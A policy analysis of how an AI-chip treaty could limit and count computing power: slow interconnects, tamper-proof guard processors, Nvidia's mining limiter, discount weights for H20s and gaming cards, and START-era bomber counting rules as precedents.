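But slow links do not stop a pod from training by itself. At 40 per cent of peak, 128 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 230 days. A treaty that banned only much larger runs could accept pods of that size, but the draft agreement's limit would require smaller ones. Sixteen H100s would take five years to perform as many operations, and they have just enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Inference is less efficient in such small groups, however, and larger models would not fit.

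Inspectors would check cables, switches and network equipment, and install cameras to detect any changes, without needing to see code or weights. Harack and colleagues expect governments to tolerate such visits fairly well, because a person walking through a data centre sees little that is secret beyond its layout and hardware. Hidden radios are a greater worry, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second, would be 500 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

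The limit would make some legitimate work impractical. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. It would be safer if this connection carried only incoming data, since a pod that serves users has to receive weights but never has to send them out. Pods that generate images or video might need looser limits and closer supervision. The limit would be unworkable for gaming computers, because a 100-gigabyte game would take nine days to download.

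Even a well-set limit would leave reinforcement learning rollouts largely unrestricted. Scher and Thiergart similarly acknowledge that slow links would not stop developers who came to spend most of their computing power on generating training data.

Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible. They give a development time of less than one year in their summary table and less than two years in their detailed discussion. Most of the equipment already exists, although inspectors would want switches whose speed they could verify.

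However, Harack and colleagues point out that operators could quickly reconfigure hardware with slow links, so the links would need constant monitoring. If a government left the treaty, its engineers could reconnect the pods and have a large training cluster again. Slow links are a good reason for inspectors to stop asking what a pod is doing, but its chips should still count toward the national total because the links don't change the chips themselves.

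### A guard processor beside the chip

A restriction would be more durable if removing it destroyed the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

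The simplest rule for such a processor is a maximum cluster size. By default, a chip would exchange data with other chips only very slowly. An owner who wanted a fast cluster would select the chips to include. The secure processors would confirm with each other which chips belonged to the cluster, add up the chips' speeds, and open the fast links only if the total was below the threshold. Traffic between the cluster and anything outside it would still be limited to a low average rate over several days, so that the owner could load data at the start of a job and collect the results at the end.

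Clusters below the threshold would be exempt from all other rules. Petrie and colleagues would also let the processor lift the limit for work that a regulator had approved and digitally signed, such as running a model known to be safe. A company could then serve a very large model on hundreds of linked chips, which would not be possible if the links always stayed slow. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version, in which the chip runs only code that an international authority has certified for one model on one type of server.

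The governments would control the rules jointly. The processor would accept new firmware (the software built into a device) only if an agreed number of parties had signed it. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install an update about every three months. To stop the parties from imposing ever harsher rules, Petrie and colleagues would let owners return at any time to a basic version that enforced only the cluster limit.

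This arrangement suits a stock ceiling better than slow cables do. A government that left the treaty would still hold chips that could not form a large cluster, and the other parties could decline to sign firmware that removed the limit. The government would have to break the enclosures, probably losing some chips, or build new chips.

Inspectors would check that the enclosures were intact and monitor the factories that made the processors. They could also send each processor a coded challenge that it could answer only with its secret key, and visit the site if the answer came late. Harack and colleagues caution that chips often break down, so a missing answer would not prove tampering. Owners would have to accept extra hardware and perhaps slower links, since encryption takes time. A flaw in the guard could also shut down many chips at once.

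None of this is ready to withstand a determined state. Petrie and colleagues expect research and development to take several years and are unsure how much security it will achieve. Their early prototype, built from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Scher and Thiergart rate the general approach as medium, with two to five years of development, but think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that parties could probably circumvent both built-in and external monitoring hardware until research has progressed substantially. They add that owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

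Gaming cards are particularly hard to restrict this way. A card constantly exchanges gigabytes of data with its computer, and a guard on the card would have to distinguish scenery data from a game from gradients from another card. Sealing the whole computer would solve that, but few buyers would accept a machine they could not open. Restricting consumer cards, as Plan A would eventually do, would therefore probably require recognising the forbidden work itself.

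### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to make a gaming card bad at one kind of work. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards in bulk to do the repetitive calculations that earned new coins, and gamers could hardly find any. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. It later extended the limiter to new versions of several other cards. It also sold separate processors for miners.

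Within months, users had recovered part of the speed lost to the limiter, and by the middle of 2022 they had recovered nearly all of it. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needed no mining, and Nvidia soon dropped the limiter.

The episode shows that a manufacturer can restrict one use of a consumer product without making it worse for most buyers, and that Nvidia will do so when it has a commercial reason. But mining was much easier to restrict than AI training would be. Ethereum miners all ran essentially the same calculation, with a recognisable pattern of memory use, whereas training takes many forms and shares its basic arithmetic with inference. Modern games also use small AI models to sharpen their images, so a card blocked from multiplying matrices would be worse for gaming.

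A treaty would also face far stronger opponents than Nvidia did. Hobbyists and small companies defeated the limiter to earn somewhat more from each card. A government that wanted a secret training cluster could assign professional engineers to the problem for years, and might have the manufacturer's help. Even if a similar limiter held, a buyer could make up for the halved speed of an exempt card by buying twice as many.

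A restriction of this kind also doesn't affect hardware that people already own. Nvidia applied its limiter only to newly made cards, and older ones still mined at full speed. Petrie and colleagues note the same problem with guarded AI chips. If the world already has enough unguarded chips to build a cluster of a certain speed, there is little point in limiting guarded clusters to lower speeds. An exemption for redesigned gaming cards would therefore have to cover only cards made after a certain date, and the treaty would need another rule for the millions of cards sold before then.

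## Setting a discount: units, weights and sub-limits

A treaty can openly favour inference chips or gaming cards by giving them a weight below one. But any ceiling also contains unstated discounts, because the same chip can score low on one measure and high on another.

### The discount hidden in the unit

An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed and as 1.2 H100s by memory bandwidth. A country with 100,000 H20s would therefore report 15,000 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 120,000 by the second.

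The table makes the same comparison for other chips, with the H100 as 1.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.61 | 45 | 0.006 |

The unit hardly matters for the B200, but it changes the LPU's count by a factor of more than 7,000.

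The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow 106 H20s outside monitored facilities by speed, but only 13 by memory capacity. Both tests apply, so a room with 14 H20s would need monitoring even though it had the arithmetic speed of only two H100s. The version on the If Anyone Builds It site, which has no memory test and a slightly higher speed limit, would allow 107 H20s. Together, those chips would have enough memory to hold the weights, gradients and averages for training a model with more than a trillion weights, though they would train it slowly.

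The count also depends on the arithmetic precision at which chips are measured. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026, or 49 times as much if developers can use the fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest chips. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country could hold about 44,000 B300s if the treaty measured them at 8 bits but only 29,000 at 4 bits, so a government with many B300s would argue for 8 bits.

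### One stock under five rules

The table shows how much the rules can differ, using an invented country as an example. The country has a ceiling of 250,000 H100-equivalents and holds 100,000 H100s, 200,000 H20s and one million RTX 5090s.

| Rule | H100s | H20s | Gaming cards | Counted total | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full count by speed | 100,000 | 30,000 | 210,000 | 340,000 | 90,000 over |
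| H20s and cards exempt | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 150,000 to spare |
| H20s and cards at half weight | 100,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 | 220,000 | 30,000 to spare |
| Sub-limits of 150,000 for data-centre chips and 100,000 for cards | 100,000 | 30,000 | 210,000 | 130,000 and 210,000 | 20,000 to spare and 110,000 over |
| Higher of speed and memory bandwidth | 100,000 | 240,000 | 540,000 | 880,000 | 630,000 over |

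Gaming cards make up over 60 per cent of the full count. Under the export formula, which counts a gaming card at roughly twice its value for training, the cards would count as about 420,000 and the whole stock as 550,000.

A full count could also have the perverse effect of forcing the country to scrap nearly all of its best data-centre chips. To get back under its ceiling, it would have to remove about 430,000 gaming cards or 90,000 H100s, and its government can't easily take graphics cards out of people's homes. Countries where many people play computer games would object to such a rule or demand a higher ceiling.

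If each chip is counted by the higher of the two measures and the total stays below 250,000, neither the country's total arithmetic speed nor its total memory bandwidth can exceed that of 250,000 H100s. The country could no longer choose H20s to add bandwidth while using little of its limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a similar rule for training runs, counting either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher.

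The drawback is that the rule counts capabilities the treaty may not be meant to limit. If the ceiling exists only to limit training, counting an H20 as 1.2 H100s overstates the danger eightfold. The second measure also needs to be chosen carefully. A rack of 256 LPUs would count as roughly 11,500 H100s by bandwidth but fewer than two by memory capacity. If memory capacity were used, the rack would be counted by its processing speed instead, as about 160 H100s.

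### A weight based on training use

For a treaty that aims only to limit training, a weight should reflect how much a class of chips could add to a training run. One way to define it is:

training-use weight = (chip's sustained training speed ÷ H100's sustained training speed) × share of the chips that a party could gather

The result is the number of H100s each chip counts as, so it replaces the chip's nominal speed in the calculation.

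The H20's weight stays at 0.15, the figure TPP gives, if H20s reach the same percentage of their peak speed as H100s do. The chips are already in data centres, so the share is close to 1. A further discount would be justified only if H20s turned out to be much less efficient in large clusters, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

The inputs are much less certain for gaming cards. In the *Puro-2B* run, each RTX 5090 sustained 207 trillion operations per second, about 0.21 of what an H100 would sustain at 8 bits with the same utilisation. If a government could gather 30 per cent of its country's cards, the weight would be 0.064, and a million cards would count as 64,000 H100s. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

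| Assumption | Relative speed | Share gathered | Weight | One million cards count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.21 | 30% | 0.064 | 64,000 |
| H100s train at 16 bits, cards at 8 | 0.52 | 30% | 0.157 | 157,000 |
| Data-centre chips train three times as fast | 0.33 | 30% | 0.100 | 100,000 |
| Cards lose efficiency in a larger cluster | 0.14 | 30% | 0.041 | 41,000 |
| Enforcement cuts the share to a third | 0.21 | 10% | 0.021 | 21,000 |
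| The government gathers every card | 0.21 | 100% | 0.21 | 213,000 |
| Highest speed and share together | 0.52 | 100% | 0.52 | 523,000 |
| Lowest speed and share together | 0.14 | 10% | 0.014 | 14,000 |

The threefold speed gap and the cut to a third come from IAPS's stockpiling study, which dealt with imports under US export controls. A government that bought or requisitioned cards from its own citizens might gather a larger share, but there is no good evidence on how many it could get.

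The highest result is nearly 40 times the lowest, so negotiators could defend almost any weight by choosing suitable assumptions. The share matters most. In the starting case, a gaming card's training speed relative to an H100 is about what its specifications suggest. Nearly all of the discount therefore relies on cards staying scattered, which depends on their owners and can change even if the hardware doesn't.

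A single weight for all gaming cards would also become outdated as the cards get faster, because the ceiling's unit is the H100, a chip from 2022. Peak training speed rose by about a quarter between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, so each model would need its own weight. The widening speed gap that IAPS forecast does not justify a lower weight, because it compares gaming cards with the data-centre chips of 2035, and gaming cards can fall further behind the newest accelerators while still gaining on the H100.

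### How makers and holders would respond

A discount makes some chips more attractive simply because they count for less. If a ceiling counts gaming cards at half weight, a manufacturer could sell twice as much computing speed in gaming cards as in data-centre chips.

According to IAPS, manufacturers currently tend to want gaming cards to be poor at large AI jobs, so that companies buy more expensive products, and Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some cards. But IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to earn money from China's AI market. A stock ceiling could have the same effect in every country that reached its limit for full-weight chips. Manufacturers would then have good reason to give gaming cards more memory and faster links.

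Holders would also respond to the weight. Suppose a government at its ceiling gives up 10,000 H100s. At the starting weight of 0.064, it could replace them with about 156,000 gaming cards. If it put all of them in data centres, they could in principle do as much training as 33,000 H100s, or about 22,000 after the efficiency loss in the table. At $2,000 each, the cards would cost about $310 million, only slightly more than the H100s. The weight is low because it assumes that most cards stay in homes, so a government would gain by gathering them.

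Better software can also make a weight too low, even if no one buys another chip. Rand's tuning of Amazon's Inferentia2, for example, made it train more than four times as fast. If a treaty body had set the weight from his first measurement, it would have undervalued the chip by more than three-quarters. A government that wants a low weight has no reason to publish such improvements and might even submit deliberately poor software for testing.

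### The bomber rules of START I and New START

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for deliberate undercounting. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and heavy bombers. But it counted many bombers as carrying far fewer weapons than they could carry.

The *START Treaty*, as published by the US State Department, counted each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads but allowed it to carry up to 20 of the missiles. An equivalent Soviet bomber counted as eight warheads and could carry up to 16 missiles. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each, although they could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

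The United States had argued for the discount because it considered bombers less likely than missiles to start a war. Pifer (2010) explains in *New START* that bombers are slower, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit. He describes favourable treatment of bombers as a central feature of US arms control policy for some 40 years.

START I also limited how far the discount could go. The rate of ten applied only to the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers, and the rate of eight only to the first 180 Soviet ones. Any further bomber counted at the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. The largest possible undercount from these aircraft was therefore:

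United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500 warheads

Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440 warheads

The rates and numbers differed, but the two sides could gain almost the same amount.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead. For missiles, it counted the warheads on board. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the same method would have given bombers a count of zero, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day. Counting each bomber as one warhead was a compromise between zero and the number of weapons stored nearby. The analysis also repeats the older argument that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike. The Congressional Research Service calls the one-warhead count arbitrary.

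Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called it a "fake" counting rule. By his estimate, it would have counted about 1,650 of the 2,100 warheads the United States then deployed and about 1,740 of Russia's 2,600, leaving out some 450 American and 860 Russian warheads, more than all other nuclear states had together.

Kristensen also objected that, because New START had no sub-limits, the rule let a country use the room it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast missiles, the weapons the discount was supposed to make less attractive. Under the previous agreement, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted weapons stored at bomber bases and had moved many of them to central storage to meet its limit. New START removed that reason to move them. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* went further, arguing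 that if Russia exploited this and other gaps, the treaty would set no real limit on its deployed warheads.

Verification problems only partly explain why each bomber was counted as one weapon. American officials said they had been willing to count actual bomber weapons, but that Russia had refused the necessary inspections. Kristensen asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, the negotiators had not chosen ten or twelve. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a website that follows Russia's arsenal, agreed that a flat count of ten would have needed no extra transparency. Similarly, a treaty body that can't measure a chip's usefulness for training doesn't have to give it the lowest plausible weight.

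Defenders of New START thought the practical loss was small. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and that 15 years under START I had shown the United States what those bombers could carry. The first official data partly supported this view. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the United States counted 144 bombers, of which only about 60 had nuclear missions, and kept an estimated 300 or fewer weapons at bomber bases. So the undercount was well below Kristensen's estimate, although the Air Force could have brought more weapons out of storage without changing the official total.

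Even under the lenient New START rule, each deployed bomber also counted as one full unit towards a separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A discount for chips might lack a second limit of this kind. Bombers are also large and expensive, and a country could buy a hundred thousand gaming cards in far less time than it could build a new fleet of bombers.

### Limits on the undercount

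A stock ceiling could include several of these safeguards. The equivalent of the 700-unit limit would be a second ceiling, with every chip counted at full speed. In the example, a country could reach 500,000 on that count by filling its whole allowance with half-weight chips. A second ceiling of 400,000 would stop it before then.

START I also capped warheads on long-range missiles at 4,900 of the 6,000 total, so a country could not use all of its unused bomber allowance for missiles. The exemption in the invented example has the same weakness that Kristensen saw in New START, because the country could use its 150,000 spare units to buy more H100s. A sub-limit of 150,000 units on data-centre chips would prevent most of that, though it would not limit gaming cards.

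Weights that rise with the number of chips would discourage governments from stockpiling gaming cards. If the first 500,000 cards counted at 0.06 each and every further card at 0.21, the million cards in the example would add 135,000 to the total, and the undercount could never exceed 75,000, however many more the country bought. Ordinary owners would still benefit from the lower weight, but a government would gain no further discount by acquiring more than 500,000 cards. The treaty body would need a reasonable estimate of how many cards the country had, because an error of 100,000 cards above the first 500,000 would change the count by 21,000.

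The treaty could also end the discount for any chips that a holder brings together. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster would work well for this because it includes chips in the same place even if nobody has connected them, so boxed gaming cards in a warehouse would lose their discount before anyone built a data centre. But a holder could keep the discount by spreading cards over rooms small enough to pass the draft's memory test. Inspectors might also find a cluster only after it had finished a 90-day training run.

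START I reduced this risk for bombers by restricting where and how each side could use them. The US State Department text prohibited basing cruise-missile bombers with other kinds. If one aircraft of a type was equipped for cruise missiles, all others of that type counted as cruise-missile bombers too, unless inspectors could tell them apart. A chip treaty could similarly keep discounted chips out of buildings with full-weight ones. If inspectors found some discounted chips training a large AI model, the treaty could withdraw the discount from all of that country's chips of the same type.

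The same text suggests an answer to poor or dishonest tests. It counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it. Many new missiles also had a minimum count based on how much weight they could lift, so that a country could not get a low count by testing with only a few warheads. For chips, the treaty body could use the best training speed anyone had demonstrated, with a minimum of 40 per cent of peak speed. Rand's first test of Inferentia2 reached only about 13 per cent, so the minimum would have applied.

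Weights would still need regular review, especially since Nvidia now releases a new generation of data-centre chips about once a year, as IFP notes. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body tighten the cluster limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If weights were changed the same way, a country that had bought many discounted chips could veto any lasting increase.

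The treaty could avoid this by making each discount expire on a fixed date unless all the major parties renewed it. A veto would then end the discount instead of preserving it. In the example, ending the half weight would raise the country's count from 220,000 to 340,000 even if it bought no chips, so the treaty would also need to set a deadline for getting rid of the excess.
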